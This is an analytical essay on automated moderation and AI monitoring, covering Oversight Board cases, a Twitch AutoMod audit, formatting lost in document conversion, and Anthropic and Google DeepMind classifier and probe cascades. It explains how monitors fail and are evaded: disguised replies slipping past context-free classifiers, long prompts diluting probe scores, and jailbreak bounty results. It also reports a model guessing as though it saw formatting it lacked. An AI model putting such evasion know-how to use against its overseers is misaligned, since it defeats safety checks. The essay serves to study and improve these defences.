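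The second figure appears in the Oversight Board's *Breast Cancer Awareness Content* (2025), which dealt with fifteen more wrongful removals. Users in eleven countries had published the posts in October and November 2024, more than three years after the change. Six had illustrations of symptoms, five showed mastectomy scars and nipple tattoos, and four had photographs with captions about people's own experience of the disease. Meta acknowledged in *Breast Cancer Awareness Content Bundle* (2025) that it had removed all fifteen in error.

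Poor text extraction can't be the whole explanation for most of these cases. The nine posts in the last two groups came with hashtags, such as #breastcancer or references to "Pink October". Hashtags are typed text, which software can read without processing an image at all. Either the component that made the decision didn't receive the hashtags, or it received them and gave them too little weight. (Fifteen appeals selected by the Board can't show how common such errors are.)

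The Board considered its recommendation on text in images fulfilled, but not its recommendation on auditing, which Meta had merged with the first. Meta also declined to guarantee human review of appeals, saying that reviewers already handled most of them except when capacity was short. The missing audit would have been especially useful because reviewers could have checked a random sample of removed posts to estimate what share of removals were wrong. A raw-record comparison of the wrong removals could then have shown which stage was responsible.

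### A language model that never sees the picture

*KidsNanny* (Panchal, Talsaniya and colleagues, March 2026) describes a commercial child-safety system of the same name that combines information from a picture and any text in it. In the first stage, an image classifier estimates whether the picture is unsafe, and an object detector labels what it contains. In the second, a text extractor reads any words in the picture, and a language model with 7 billion parameters uses those words and the object labels to give a final verdict and an explanation. The language model never receives the pixels, which keeps it fast.

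The second stage runs if the first finds the image unsafe or ambiguous, or if the text extractor finds any words. So the extractor, or some quicker text detector, has to examine every image before the system can skip the second stage. The 11.7 milliseconds quoted for the first stage therefore probably understates the time needed to process a harmless picture without text.

Panchal and colleagues tested the system on 1,054 images (683 unsafe and 371 safe) from the sexual content category of UnsafeBench, a public test set. They compared the system with models that process images and language together, including LlavaGuard. The false-alarm rates below are calculated from their reported precision, the share of flags that are correct.

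| System | Recall | False-alarm rate | Gap | Time per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KidsNanny, first stage only | 89.0% | 35.8% | 0.53 | 11.7 ms |
| KidsNanny, both stages | 89.3% | 33.2% | 0.56 | 120 ms |
| LlavaGuard | 83.0% | 24.5% | 0.58 | 4,138 ms |

The second stage increased the number of unsafe images caught from 608 to 610 and reduced false alarms from 133 to 123. LlavaGuard missed more unsafe images but raised fewer false alarms, so the two systems separate safe from unsafe images about equally well. KidsNanny's clear advantage is that it is 34 times faster.

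The second stage should matter most when an image's safety depends on its words. Panchal and colleagues identified 44 such images, 25 of them unsafe. KidsNanny caught all 25, compared with 21 for ShieldGemma-2, another model that reads images directly, and 14 for LlavaGuard. KidsNanny also flagged 8 of the 19 safe images. With only 25 unsafe images in the sample, its true recall could still be as low as about 89%.

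Panchal and colleagues' claim that the second stage is the primary detection mechanism for these images is hard to accept as it stands, given their totals. The 25 images are part of the full test set, where the second stage raised the number caught by only two. If the first stage had missed 15 of the 25, for example, the second stage must have caught those 15 but wrongly cleared at least 13 other unsafe images that the first stage had caught. Or the first stage may have already flagged almost all of the 25. The first stage's separate score on these images would show which happened.

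This design risks clearing unsafe images, because the language model can't check an object label against the picture. But a system like this might well have spared the Brazilian post. If the extractor could read Portuguese, the model would have received labels for uncovered breasts together with a title about breast cancer.

The company that makes KidsNanny ran all these tests, and its staff chose the images for the text subsets. Panchal and colleagues call this a direct conflict of interest.

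### When matching replaces judgement

Platforms also save effort by reusing old decisions. Once reviewers decide that an image breaks the rules, software can convert it into a string of data called a *hash* and store the hash in a bank. When another post contains a matching image, the software applies the stored decision without a person or classifier checking the new post.

The Oversight Board's *Colombian police cartoon* (2022) shows how one wrong entry in an image bank can get a post removed. In September 2020, a Facebook user in Colombia posted a cartoon based on the crest of the national police, with three officers beating a person on the ground. Sixteen months later, Meta removed it because it matched an image in a bank for criminal organizations. A reviewer had mistakenly added the cartoon to the bank. Meta's procedure required two reviewers to agree on each entry in this type of bank,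 so either both made the same error or the safeguard didn't work.

Meta removed other copies of the cartoon too. Users appealed 215 of the removals, and reviewers upheld 210 of those appeals (98%). Every case involved the same cartoon, so reviewers were inconsistent in rejecting the other five. The Colombian user's appeal was apparently one of those five. Meta rejected it under a different rule, against incitement to violence, and later admitted that this decision was also wrong.

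The matching software worked correctly, because the images really were the same. More sensitive matching would have made the problem worse by finding more copies. A bank's average accuracy can also hide this kind of error. For example, if a bank has 10,000 entries and the only wrong one is a popular cartoon that leads to 5,000 removals a month, while each correct entry leads to 10, then 0.01% of the entries cause almost 5% of the removals, all of them wrong.

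An image hash also leaves out the caption and everything else around the picture. This matters little for child abuse images, which no caption could make acceptable, but it matters more for a rule against praising criminal organizations, because an image has the same hash whether a post shares it to condemn a group or to praise it. Outsiders could not easily check how Meta handled this. CDT (2022), a US digital-rights group, told the Board that Meta had published little about the bank.

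Successful appeals restored individual posts, but the entry stayed in the bank and could keep causing other removals. Meta's system for detecting entries with many successful appeals alerted an engineering team around the time of the Colombian removal, but nobody had reviewed the entry when the Board raised the case a month later. Meta then withdrew the entry and reversed the remaining removals. It also barred the Board from publishing the total number.

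Meta's response, *Oversight Board Selects a Case Regarding a Comment with a Cartoon* (2022), describes an "appeals circuit breaker" that suspends a bank entry after a small number of successful appeals until someone reviews it. Meta expected to use this in more of its banks, and some teams already identified heavily appealed entries within 48 hours. The company refused to publish error rates for each policy, partly because a later step may correct an earlier error. That is a fair point about individual posts, but in the cartoon case appeals corrected 210 errors without removing their source.

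This kind of circuit breaker works only for wrongful removals, because it relies on appeals from the people affected, and nobody appeals when a harmful image is missing from the bank.

### Detected and left up

In two cases from May 2025, Meta's software did detect the harmful posts. The Oversight Board's *Emojis Targeting Black People* (2026) concerned two users who used monkey emojis to refer to Black people. One, in Brazil, posted a film scene in which two men argue over who owns a monkey. Text on the video labeled the men with the names of two Spanish football clubs and referred to young Brazilian players, and the caption was a single monkey emoji. The other user replied on Instagram to a video condemning a racist incident in Ireland, and wrote of looking forward to having "fun" in the street with people represented by monkey emojis.

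Some people use coded language, known as *algospeak*, to get around automated moderation. A platform can't deal with racist uses of the monkey emoji by banning it. The Board examined the 150 most popular public posts containing the emoji and found that most were about actual monkeys or were lighthearted jokes. In discussions of Black people, some users used it as an insult, while others were describing racism they had encountered.

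Meta's classifiers identified both posts as possible violations but took no action. In the Brazilian case, the classifier rated the post acceptable. Meta says its systems analyse all elements of a post. If so, the classifier misjudged the post, but the Board did not test whether the words on the video had reached the classifier. The Irish case is closer to a front-end failure. A preliminary check could not confidently identify the comment as English, so the software made no decision about its content, even though any English speaker could have read it.

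Human review didn't correct either mistake. Twelve people reported the Brazilian post and 62 reported the Irish comment, but Meta didn't prioritize the reports for human review. After the users appealed, reviewers left both up. Human reviewers also depend on software to prepare the content they see. A fault in the software that translates and assigns cases had sent the Brazilian post, without a usable translation, to a reviewer who didn't know Portuguese.

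Meta had also made choices that favored leaving such posts up. It told the Board that its classifiers prioritize explicit violations, to limit wrongful removals. Since January 2025, it has generally removed hateful content only after a report from a user or a partner organization, with exceptions such as countries in crisis. A hateful post that nobody reports may therefore stay up even if a classifier recognizes it, and better image processing or a better language model would not change that.

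Since then, Meta has used large language models more widely to recheck content, mainly content that its systems have flagged for removal. These models played no part in the emoji cases. Suppose a classifier flags 600 hateful posts and 100 harmless ones, and misses another 400 hateful posts. A language model then rechecks the 700 flagged posts and clears 80 of the harmless ones, but also 30 of the hateful ones. Wrongful removals fall from 100 to 20, while misses rise from 400 to 430. Even a perfect language model would eliminate only the wrongful removals and leave all 400 misses, because it never receives those posts.

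A second opinion of this kind might have saved the breast cancer post, which a classifier had flagged for removal, but it would not have helped with the Brazilian emoji post, which a classifier had cleared. To reduce misses, the language model has to read some of the posts that the classifiers leave up. Selecting posts that users have reported would take little extra work and would have included both emoji posts.

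In an April 2026 update to its *Emojis Targeting Black People Bundle* (2025), Meta said it updates its training data roughly every day and continuously monitors the precision of its hateful conduct classifiers. A classifier can have excellent precision and still miss almost every violating post, so monitoring precision does not detect these misses. Meta also trains these classifiers on reports that people have reviewed, and in the emoji cases the reviewers were wrong. If those decisions entered the training data, they would have trained the classifiers to treat the posts as acceptable.

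Meta is introducing systems that could address more of the problem. They are built on large language models, according to Bloomberg's *Meta to Reduce Role of Outside Content Moderators in Favor of AI* (2026). Meta (2026) announced that they can adapt to new slang and emoji meanings and that they work in languages spoken by 98% of people online, whereas its previous systems covered about 80 languages. Meta's *Transforming content enforcement with AI* (2026) reports that in early tests, one system found more than twice as much prohibited sexual solicitation as human reviewers did, with over 60% fewer mistakes. Another stopped 5,000 scam attempts a day that no review team had caught. Unlike a second opinion on flagged posts, these systems find violations that earlier stages missed. For hateful posts, the gain will also depend on whether Meta lets the systems act before anyone complains.

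### Complete text, poor judgement

Chat messages on Twitch, a live-streaming platform, are a useful comparison because they are already text. Streamers can turn on AutoMod, a machine-learning tool that holds back messages in categories they select. Shukla, Chong and colleagues (2025), in *Silencing Empowerment, Allowing Bigotry*, audited AutoMod between December 2024 and January 2025. They created private streams so that no one outside the research team would see the messages. One automated account sent messages, another recorded which ones appeared in the chat, and a third recorded which ones AutoMod blocked and why.

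The main test used more than 107,000 messages from four research datasets, with AutoMod's discrimination and slur filters at their strictest setting. The gap is again recall minus the false-alarm rate.

| Dataset | Type of hateful message | Miss rate | False-alarm rate | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SBIC | Real comments, rated offensive by every annotator | 81% | 9% | 0.10 |
| DynaHate | Synthetic, designed to fool classifiers | 59% | 41% | 0.00 |
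| ToxiGen | Synthetic, mostly without slurs | 93% | 2% | 0.05 |
| Implicit Hate Corpus | Real, hate expressed indirectly | 94% | 3% | 0.03 |
| All four | | 78% | 16% | 0.06 |

AutoMod missed the smallest share of hateful messages on DynaHate, but it blocked harmless messages there just as often as hateful ones. This was its worst result, which measuring recall alone would hide.

AutoMod seems to miss hateful messages because it relies heavily on slurs to detect them. Shukla and colleagues found that about 90% of the hateful messages it missed contained no profanity. They took 110 missed messages that were offensive but contained no slurs, and replaced the neutral name of each group with a slur for the same group. AutoMod blocked all 110. Small changes to the spelling or punctuation of offensive terms made messages harder to catch, and some types of change reduced recall from 100% to 4%.

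Twitch's AutoMod filter also produces false alarms because it relies on sensitive words. Twitch's guidelines allow such words in an empowering context or as terms of endearment. But when researchers had a language model write harmless statements that used them in educational or empowering ways, AutoMod blocked 89.5% of the statements at a moderate setting and 98.5% at the strictest. A streamer who wants to protect members of a minority could therefore stop them from discussing their own experiences, while insults in polite vocabulary get through.

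The audit also found that some messages never appeared in the chat even though AutoMod had not blocked them. Most contained particular slurs, so Shukla and colleagues suspect that Twitch runs an undocumented, platform-wide filter before AutoMod. An auditor who counted only AutoMod's decisions would have recorded these messages as misses, although no viewer saw them.

To find out whether the text itself was the obstacle, the researchers gave messages from the same sources to seven openly available language models, along with Twitch's community guidelines. The models' recall ranged from 72% to 86%, compared with 24% for AutoMod in this test. They also did much better on a score that combines recall with precision, so they weren't simply flagging everything. One of them had only 2 billion parameters. The evidence was in the text, and AutoMod failed to use it. (Twitch has to moderate live chat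 within moments, which may explain why it chose a simpler tool, but not why the tool performs at chance on one of the datasets.)

AutoMod also appears to judge each message separately. When the researchers mixed 100 hateful messages with 100 harmless ones, it blocked the same 35 hateful messages as when they sent the hateful ones alone. Judging messages separately can't explain the misses in the main test, where the messages were hateful on their own, but it would matter for a remark like the Irish comment, whose meaning depended partly on the video above it. Shukla and colleagues did not measure AutoMod's miss rate on conversations of that kind.

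## Colour and highlighting lost when documents are converted to text

Converting an office document to text can keep every word and still lose emphasis that the author showed with colour or highlighting. Suppose a company's password policy lists twenty requirements in black and one in red, which forbids sending temporary passwords by email. If the converter keeps only the words, all 21 requirements look equally important, and neither an AI agent following the policy nor a monitor checking the agent can tell which one the author stressed.

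### How a Word file stores formatting

A Word document is a ZIP archive of files written in XML, a format that labels data with tags. One of these files holds the body of the document, divided into paragraphs and then into *runs*, stretches of text with identical formatting. Each run contains its words and a separate list of properties, such as bold, font colour or highlighting. A program that reads the words and skips the properties gets a complete, readable text with no formatting.

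A Word file is an archive that stores headers, footers and footnotes in separate files from the body, so a converter that reads only the body misses them. In *When File Ingestion Misleads Language Models*, Li (2026) tested six tools that extract text from Word files. The most thorough tool dropped one kind of visible content, and two others dropped six kinds, including footers and text boxes. In a sample of 1,000 real Word documents, 56% had text in a footer and 13% had footnotes.

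Companies accept such losses because extracting text costs roughly a hundredth as much as turning pages into images for a model to read, according to Li. Many converters produce Markdown, a simple notation with symbols for bold, italics and strikethrough but none for colour or highlighting. *Beyond the Editing Canvas* (2026) points out that companies rarely state which version of a file their model receives.

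### Finding the requirements an author marked

In *What the Author Wrote, What the Agent Reads*, Amazon researchers Zhao, Pandey and Misra (2026) measured how this loss affects a model's answers. They scanned 6,462 real policy documents in Word format and found that 32.8% contained red text or highlighting, and 10.3% had it on a sentence that states an obligation.

They built a test from 84 of these documents, which contained 332 requirements marked in red or by highlighting and 4,192 unmarked ones. They left out documents in which only the marked requirements used urgent words, because a model could have found those requirements without any formatting. They then gave Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 each document as converted by one of several tools and asked it to list every requirement the author had singled out for special attention.

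The correct answers came from the run properties in the original files. A simple program, rather than an AI grader, scored the replies. It counted a requirement as found if the reply contained four consecutive content words from the requirement's opening. The main comparison used the 76 documents that every tool could convert to a manageable length.

The main measure was *F1*, which combines recall with precision, the share of listed requirements that the author had really marked:

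F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

F1 is low if either precision or recall is low. For example, a precision of 0.9 and a recall of 0.1 give an F1 of 0.18, although their ordinary average is 0.5. The recall figures below are calculated from the reported F1 and precision.

| Converter | F1 | Precision | Recall | False-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon parser | 0.690 | 82% | 59% | 1.1% |
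| docx2python | 0.586 | 80% | 46% | 1.0% |
| Docling | 0.150 | 20% | 12% | 4.3% |
| Plain text | 0.075 | 44% | 4% | 0.5% |

The Amazon parser, which the researchers wrote, puts tags around coloured and highlighted text and adds a label such as "critical warning". The open-source tool docx2python keeps the formatting but adds no labels. Its score contradicts the paper's statement that all mature converters lose this information. Docling, another open-source converter, did far worse.

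Missing words did not cause the low scores. In another experiment, on 68 documents, Zhao and colleagues put the output of three converters through the same later steps, which extracted and reorganized the content. The final text still contained 67% of the marked requirements with the Amazon parser, 63% with docx2python and 61% with Docling, but the F1 scores were 0.503, 0.258 and 0.084 respectively. The three converters would score about equally on a test of how much text survives.

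### What the wording gives away

A model might be able to infer from the wording which requirements an author had marked. To test this, Zhao and colleagues trained a classifier on the words and letter sequences of the requirements, then ran it on documents left out of its training. Its AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen marked requirement scores higher than a randomly chosen unmarked one, was 0.664. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. A rule that looked for urgent words had an AUC of only 0.508, and sentence length had an AUC of 0.492.

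The wording is therefore only a weak guide to which requirements are marked. If a higher score always means a requirement is more likely to be marked, recall can exceed the false-alarm rate by at most 2 × AUC − 1, which is 0.33 here. With the Amazon parser, Claude reached a gap of 0.58, above that limit.

The paper calls 0.664 a ceiling for any method that ignores formatting. That is too strong, because one classifier's score shows only the minimum that can be learned from the text, and a better classifier might find more. Still, it would have to score much higher to match the model's result with formatting.

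### Which formatting matters

The researchers then ran an *ablation*, removing one type of formatting at a time from their parser's output and leaving the words unchanged. Average F1 per document fell by 0.302 without highlighting and by 0.262 without colour. Removing bold, italics, strikethrough or the fixed-width font used for computer code changed it by no more than 0.003. Without colour, F1 fell from 0.699 to 0.214 on documents that used colour to mark requirements, but barely changed on documents that used highlighting.

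Zhao and colleagues attribute the result to how often each kind of formatting is used. One document contained over a thousand pieces of bold text, and bolding every heading and defined term doesn't single anything out. If bold appears in 60% of important requirements and 55% of the others, a judge that relies on it gets a gap of only 0.05 between the two rates. If highlighting appears in 40% of important requirements and 1% of the others, the gap is 0.39.

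This is plausible, but the experiment can't confirm it. The researchers defined a marked requirement as one in red or highlighted, so a requirement stressed only in bold counted as unmarked. Under that definition, bold could hardly have helped. The ablation does establish that the model relied on the colour and highlighting tags rather than some other feature of the parser's output.

Rare formatting can also matter a lot where it occurs. *ParseBench-2* (Doulcet, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a test of document converters, rates a lost highlight as a minor error and lost strikethrough as a critical one, because deleted text then reads as if it were still in force. In the Amazon scan, 35 documents contained manual strikethrough and 359 had colour or highlighting on a requirement, so an average over documents gives strikethrough little weight.

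The best converter in *ParseBench-2* scored 93.6 out of 100 for formatting. (LlamaIndex made both the converter and the test.) But the formatting test doesn't cover font colour, so a converter could turn all red text black without losing a point.

### A failure without an error message

Every converter in the Amazon study returned well-formed output for every document, and none raised an error or reported missing content. An operator who checked that the conversion had finished and that the output had the right format and a plausible length would have found nothing wrong.

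The model's replies didn't reveal the problem either. With Docling's output, Claude could have listed nothing, but it guessed, listing requirements as though it could see which ones the author had marked. Its rates correspond to about 40 correct answers and 180 wrong ones across the full set of requirements.

With plain text, the same calculation gives about 14 correct answers and 21 wrong ones, so the model mostly did hold back. The paper's warning that lost formatting makes an agent assert more therefore applies to Docling but not to plain text. Docling keeps some formatting in Word files, and the model may have mistaken the remaining formatting for emphasis, though the researchers did not test this.

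They repeated the task with five other models, and F1 on plain text never exceeded 0.075. The paper also argues that missing formatting makes some models extremely cautious, citing Claude Sonnet 5, which had 96% precision and 9% recall. But those figures match that model's F1 of 0.164 with the Amazon parser, when the tags were present. Its failure there was an error of judgement. It had passed a control test in which the document named the important requirements in ordinary words.

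Some models do better if the converter explains what the formatting means. In a test whose design Zhao and colleagues fixed in advance, adding labels such as "critical warning" to text that already had colour tags raised average F1 by 0.085. The increase was barely statistically significant and was clear in three of the six models.

### Checks during conversion

The loss isn't visible in the output, so the researchers recommend checks inside the converter. Whenever their parser reports formatting, it now verifies that it has found the formatted text. This check exposed a defect that had already affected one of their published tables, though they don't say which.

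The check catches formatting that has no text, but it misses the failure the study is about, in which text loses its formatting. If a parser never detects a highlight, the check has nothing to verify. Catching that failure takes an independent count. For example, a separate program could count the highlighted runs in the original file and raise an alarm if a document with 12 of them is converted to text with none.

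Zhao and colleagues report two other defects in their parser. It had tagged ordinary black text in tables as coloured, so they had to rerun the test of labels. It had also ignored headers, footers and footnotes, which they discovered only when they tried the *Office Comprehension Benchmark* (2026), a set of questions written at Microsoft about Office files. Their parser scored zero on questions about headers and footers, while another converter scored 100%. Fixing this and similar gaps raised their overall score from 0.853 to 0.959.

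Bertaglia, Gui and colleagues (2026) came to a similar view in *Traceable by Design*, a project in the Netherlands that used a language model to find the topics raised in 4,322 responses to a European Commission consultation on online consumer protection. They concluded that the real bottlenecks were text extraction and *chunking*, which means splitting a text into passages for the model to read. If the extraction software reads straight across two columns instead of down each one, it scrambles the sentences before the model receives them, and no change to the model's instructions can repair that. They based this conclusion on their experience of building the system and did not measure how many errors each stage caused. Only 259 of the documents were PDFs that needed text extraction, although these included the long position papers from institutions.

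Their system decides which PDF passages to send to the model with a simple formula:

score = 0.55 × length + 0.45 × share of letters − 0.35 × digits

Each component ranges from 0 to 1, and the system normally skips passages that score below 0.50. A short recommendation with a length component of 0.2, a letter component of 0.8 and a digit component of 0.1 scores 0.435, so the model would receive it only if a rule that guarantees minimum coverage let it through. Bertaglia and colleagues acknowledge that the formula works poorly for tables and itemized recommendations, which may contain much of the substance.

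But the system records every passage it skips and flags any document that lost more than two pages during cleaning, so a user can check whether a topic is missing because nobody raised it or because the model never read the relevant passage.

Another of their safeguards requires the model to support each topic with an exact quotation, and 99.1% of the quotations matched the source paragraph. But the source paragraph is itself extracted text, so this check would not catch a sentence that the extraction software had scrambled.

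### A monitor that reads the same text

The models in these studies answered questions or extracted topics, and none acted as a monitor. But when a decision depends on formatting that conversion removes, any reader of the converted text is limited in the same way. If a converter drops strikethrough, for example, no reader can tell a contract with a struck-out clause from one in which the clause still applies. A monitor that searches documents for credit card numbers can still find them when red text turns black.

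*ParseBench* (Zhang, Acosta and colleagues, 2026), an earlier LlamaIndex test, gives the example of a struck-out price of $49.99 next to a current price of $39.99. After conversion to text, both prices look valid. An agent might then charge a customer the old price, and a monitor reading the same text would find that price in the document and approve the charge. Giving the agent and the monitor the same text prevents an interpretation conflict between them, but both can still accept something the document's author ruled out.

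The same test also gives evidence that converters lose formatting. On PDF pages, Docling scored 66.9% for preserving text and reading order but 1.0% for preserving formatting such as strikethrough and bold. The formatting score does not cover colour or highlighting. LlamaIndex sells a competing product, which came first in the test.

The effect in the Amazon study is a poor guide to how much a typical monitor would lose. The researchers tested their own parser on a task they designed so that the answer depended on formatting. Only 38 of the 326 Microsoft questions they used depended on formatting. On those, their parser scored 0.816 and Docling 0.408, a smaller difference than in their own test. Red text also doesn't always mark something important, since it may be a draft comment or a blank to fill in. The labels taken from the files agreed fairly well with labels taken from images of the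 pages, but no human annotators have checked them.

For a monitor that enforces written policies, keeping the formatting is still cheap compared with the alternatives. The Amazon parser makes no language model calls, and its output is about twice as long as plain text. An operator could also have a model read page images only for documents with colour or highlighting on an obligation. If reading images costs 100 times as much as extracting text and 10.3% of documents need it, the average cost per document is about 11 times that of text extraction.

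## Two-stage screening of chatbot conversations

A conversation with a chatbot is already text, so a monitor can read it without a converter that might drop a highlight or a footnote. The obstacle is the volume of conversations. Checking every one with a model about as capable as the chatbot can double the cost of running it, so companies screen all traffic with a cheap method and pass only part of it to a language model.

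Two production designs of this kind appeared in January 2026. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic stops its Claude models from helping people make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes how Google DeepMind detects requests for help with cyberattacks. Both designs start with a probe but handle a high probe score differently.

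### Judging a reply together with its question

Anthropic's previous system had one classifier for the user's prompt and another for the model's reply. The reply classifier never received the prompt, so attackers could get harmful answers past it in wording that looked innocent without the prompt.

This is a case of dropped content, because the same reply can be harmful after one question and harmless after another.

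Disguising an answer also makes the model less useful to the attacker. When Cunningham and colleagues applied two disguises to a graduate-level science test, the accuracy of Claude Opus 4 fell from 74.2% to 32.3% with one and to 49% with the other. Neither disguise depended on the question being missing, so these figures are only a rough guide to attacks that do. But the gap between the two results suggests that attackers could find disguises that reduce accuracy less.

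Anthropic's solution was an *exchange classifier*, which evaluates the reply in the context of the prompt as the model writes it, and can stop the reply partway through. Caching lets the classifier process the prompt only once.

To test the classifiers, Anthropic offered outside testers a top reward of $25,000 to $35,000, depending on the round, for a jailbreak that would work on eight forbidden questions. A *high-risk vulnerability* was an attack that got the model to answer more than five of the eight with at least half the detail an unguarded model would give. Testers found 13 such vulnerabilities in 695,000 queries against the separate classifiers and 2 in 226,000 against the exchange classifier.

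That is less than half the rate, but the numbers are small. If the two systems were equally robust, a result at least this favorable would occur by chance about a quarter of the time. The comparison also doesn't separate the effect of added context from that of a stronger model. The exchange classifier was the old prompt classifier with more text as input, but the reply classifier it replaced was built on a smaller model. The new system also cost 50% more to run.

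### Where a cascade spends its money

To reduce the cost, Anthropic put a smaller exchange classifier in front of a larger one. The smaller one costs about a third as much per exchange and reads everything. About 10% of traffic then goes on to the larger one. If the smaller classifier costs 1 unit per exchange and the larger one costs 3, the average cost per exchange is

1 + 0.10 × 3 = 1.3

The smaller classifier accounts for 77% of the total cost (1 / 1.3). Halving its cost would save 38% of the total, while halving the share of traffic it escalates would save only 12%.

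By the same arithmetic, running the larger classifier on everything would take 3 / 1.3 = 2.3 times as much compute as the cascade. The measured saving was smaller. The new system used 5.4 times less compute than the first exchange classifier, but a more efficient large classifier would have cut compute by a factor of 3 without a cascade. The cascade therefore accounts for a factor of 1.8, and Cunningham and colleagues don't explain why this is lower than 2.3.

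The two classifiers have different thresholds because their false alarms have different consequences. When the larger one flags an exchange, the user gets a refusal, so Anthropic set its threshold such that, on its own, it would flag 0.1% of WildChat, a public collection of real chatbot conversations. A false alarm from the smaller classifier wastes only some computing, so Anthropic set that threshold low enough to escalate "the vast majority" of attacks in its internal test collections.

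The low threshold protects the cascade's recall, but Anthropic could set it using only attacks it already had. The paper doesn't report the smaller classifier's recall, which could be lower on new kinds of attack.

### A probe in place of the small classifier

Since most of the money went on the stage that reads everything, Anthropic replaced it with a probe. As a language model processes text, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers, called *activations*, for every token. A *linear probe* multiplies each number by a learned weight and adds up the results:

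score of token *t* = w · x_t + b

Here x_t is the list of activations, w the list of weights and b a constant. The chatbot has to compute its activations anyway, so the only extra computation is this one sum. For a model with 27 billion parameters, Cunningham and colleagues estimate that the sum takes about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token. A separate classifier with 4 billion parameters needs about 8 billion operations per token, roughly 20,000 times as many.

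Training such a probe to work on unfinished replies is awkward because the training labels apply to whole exchanges. If two exchanges begin identically and only one turns harmful, ordinary training would push the probe towards a score of 50% on the shared opening, even though the opening is harmless.

Anthropic's training method weights each token in proportion to the exponential of its score, so a token that scores 3 counts about 400 times as much as one that scores −3. Training therefore barely penalizes the probe for giving a low score to the harmless opening of a harmful exchange, but penalizes it heavily for a confident false alarm in a harmless exchange.

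The method also averages scores over 16 tokens so that a single odd token doesn't set off the alarm. If one token scores 8 and the other fifteen score −1, the average is −0.44.

On about 7,000 exchanges from earlier attack tests, the best version of the probe missed about 1.4% of attacks. With all three set to flag 0.1% of WildChat, it did better than the small classifier it was meant to replace and almost as well as the large one. However, it flagged more harmless scientific questions, and the test covered only exchanges up to 20,000 tokens long.

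Combining the probe with the large classifier worked better than using either alone. Their scores on attacks were less correlated than those of the two text classifiers, although all three were trained on the same kind of data. This fits the earlier evidence that adding a different type of detector helps more than adding a second language model.

In the final system, which guards Claude Sonnet 4.5, the probe follows every exchange and escalates those that score above a threshold. The large classifier then reads them, and a weighted sum of the two scores decides:

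final score = 0.55 × probe score + 0.45 × classifier score

If the cut-off were 0, an exchange with a probe score of 2 would pass only if the classifier's score were below about −2.4. The classifier's score can therefore outweigh the probe's, but only if it reflects fairly high confidence.

| System | Relative cost | Refusals in production | High-risk vulnerabilities found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate prompt and reply classifiers | 100 | 0.073% | 13 in 695,000 queries |
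| Exchange classifier | 150 | 0.038% | 2 in 226,000 |
| Small classifier, then large | 27.8 | 0.036% | 5 in 569,000 |
| Probe, then large classifier | 3.5 | 0.050% | 1 in 198,000 |

The final system clearly costs less, at about one-eighth the cost of the cascade without a probe and about one-fortieth that of the single exchange classifier. Its refusal rate is a smaller improvement than it seems. Cunningham and colleagues compare its rate of 0.05% with the 0.38% of a system published in 2025, but their own version of the older design refused only 0.073%, and both intermediate systems refused less than the final one.

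The evidence on robustness is stronger when the three newer systems are combined. They had 8 high-risk vulnerabilities in 993,000 queries, compared with 13 in 695,000 for the old design, a gap that chance would produce about one time in twenty. But the rounds were not identical, as Anthropic changed the rewards and half of the questions along the way and gave later testers sample questions to practise on.

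In over 1,700 hours of work on the final system, no tester found a jailbreak that answered all eight questions in half the detail of an unguarded model. Testers in the bounty program found none in the cascade without a probe either, but experts outside the program later did, with a great deal of effort and automated tools. A bounty program that finds no such jailbreak is therefore weak evidence that none exists. Cunningham and colleagues also learned that bugs in the software around the classifiers could work as jailbreaks, however good the classifiers were.

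In a month of real traffic, the probe escalated about 5.5% of exchanges. At that rate, the large classifier reads 55,000 of every million exchanges, and the other 945,000 pass on the probe's score alone. About 500 are refused.

An auditor could look for harmful conversations that the first stage missed by running the large classifier on a random sample of those it didn't flag. But if one in 100,000 of these is harmful, a sample of 10,000 has only about a 10% chance of containing one. Testing with collections of deliberate attacks is more practical, although they can't include kinds of attack that nobody has thought of yet.

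### Pooling scores over long inputs

Google DeepMind's probe reads only the user's input, using activations from one middle layer of Gemini 2.5 Flash. It produces at least one score per token, and the system has to pool these into one score for the whole prompt. Pooling acts as a small front end, because the pooling rule determines how much a few harmful tokens can affect the decision.

The simplest rule is to average the token scores. Suppose a harmful request has 50 tokens that score 4 each, every other token scores −1, and the threshold is 0. In a prompt of 100 tokens, the average is 1.5 and the probe flags it. If the same request is in a prompt of 10,000 tokens, the average is −0.975 and the probe misses it.

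An *attention probe* learns which tokens to weight more heavily in the average, but a long enough prompt can still dilute the harmful ones. If each of the 50 harmful tokens has 100 times the weight of an ordinary one, they make up 84% of the total weight in a prompt of 1,000 tokens but only 0.6% in one of 900,000. Training only on short prompts does not teach the probe the far more extreme weights that a long prompt would require.

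Taking the highest token score instead of the average prevents harmless text from diluting the score, but harmless text can still raise it. If one harmless token in a million scores above the threshold by accident, the chance of a false alarm is 0.1% for a prompt of 1,000 tokens and 59% for a prompt of 900,000 tokens.

Kramár and colleagues tested two new designs that rely on maxima. *MultiMax* runs several scorers in parallel, takes the highest token score from each, and adds up the results. The *max of rolling means* slides a ten-token window along the prompt, computes an attention-weighted average inside each window, and keeps the highest average. This way, a harmful passage is averaged with only a few neighbouring tokens, and a single stray token can't easily raise the alarm.

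Almost all of the probes were trained only on short prompts. The long test prompts contained computer code, sometimes with a short harmful request added. The harmless ones averaged over 900,000 tokens.

| Pooling rule | Long attacks missed | Long harmless prompts flagged | Short attacks missed | Overall error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of all tokens | 99.1% | 0.5% | 13.7% | 6.18% |
| Attention-weighted average | 87.9% | 0.0% | 10.0% | 3.53% |
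| Highest running average | 1.7% | 13.6% | 11.4% | 8.63% |
| MultiMax | 0.4% | 7.8% | 15.3% | 5.35% |
| Max of rolling means | 3.0% | 1.2% | 8.6% | 2.64% |
| Attention, also trained on long prompts | 1.3% | 1.2% | 9.4% | 2.38% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash as the judge, no probe | 6.1% | 0.7% | 8.6% | 2.04% |

The two kinds of average behave on long prompts as the arithmetic predicts. Kramár and colleagues write that the attention probe raises too many false alarms on long inputs, but by their own figures it raised none and missed 88% of the attacks. The max of rolling means, which they selected for further work, avoids most false alarms and most misses. It missed 3.0% of long attacks, which is probably seven prompts, because the miss rates on long attacks fit a sample of 231 prompts rather than the 1,718 that the paper lists.

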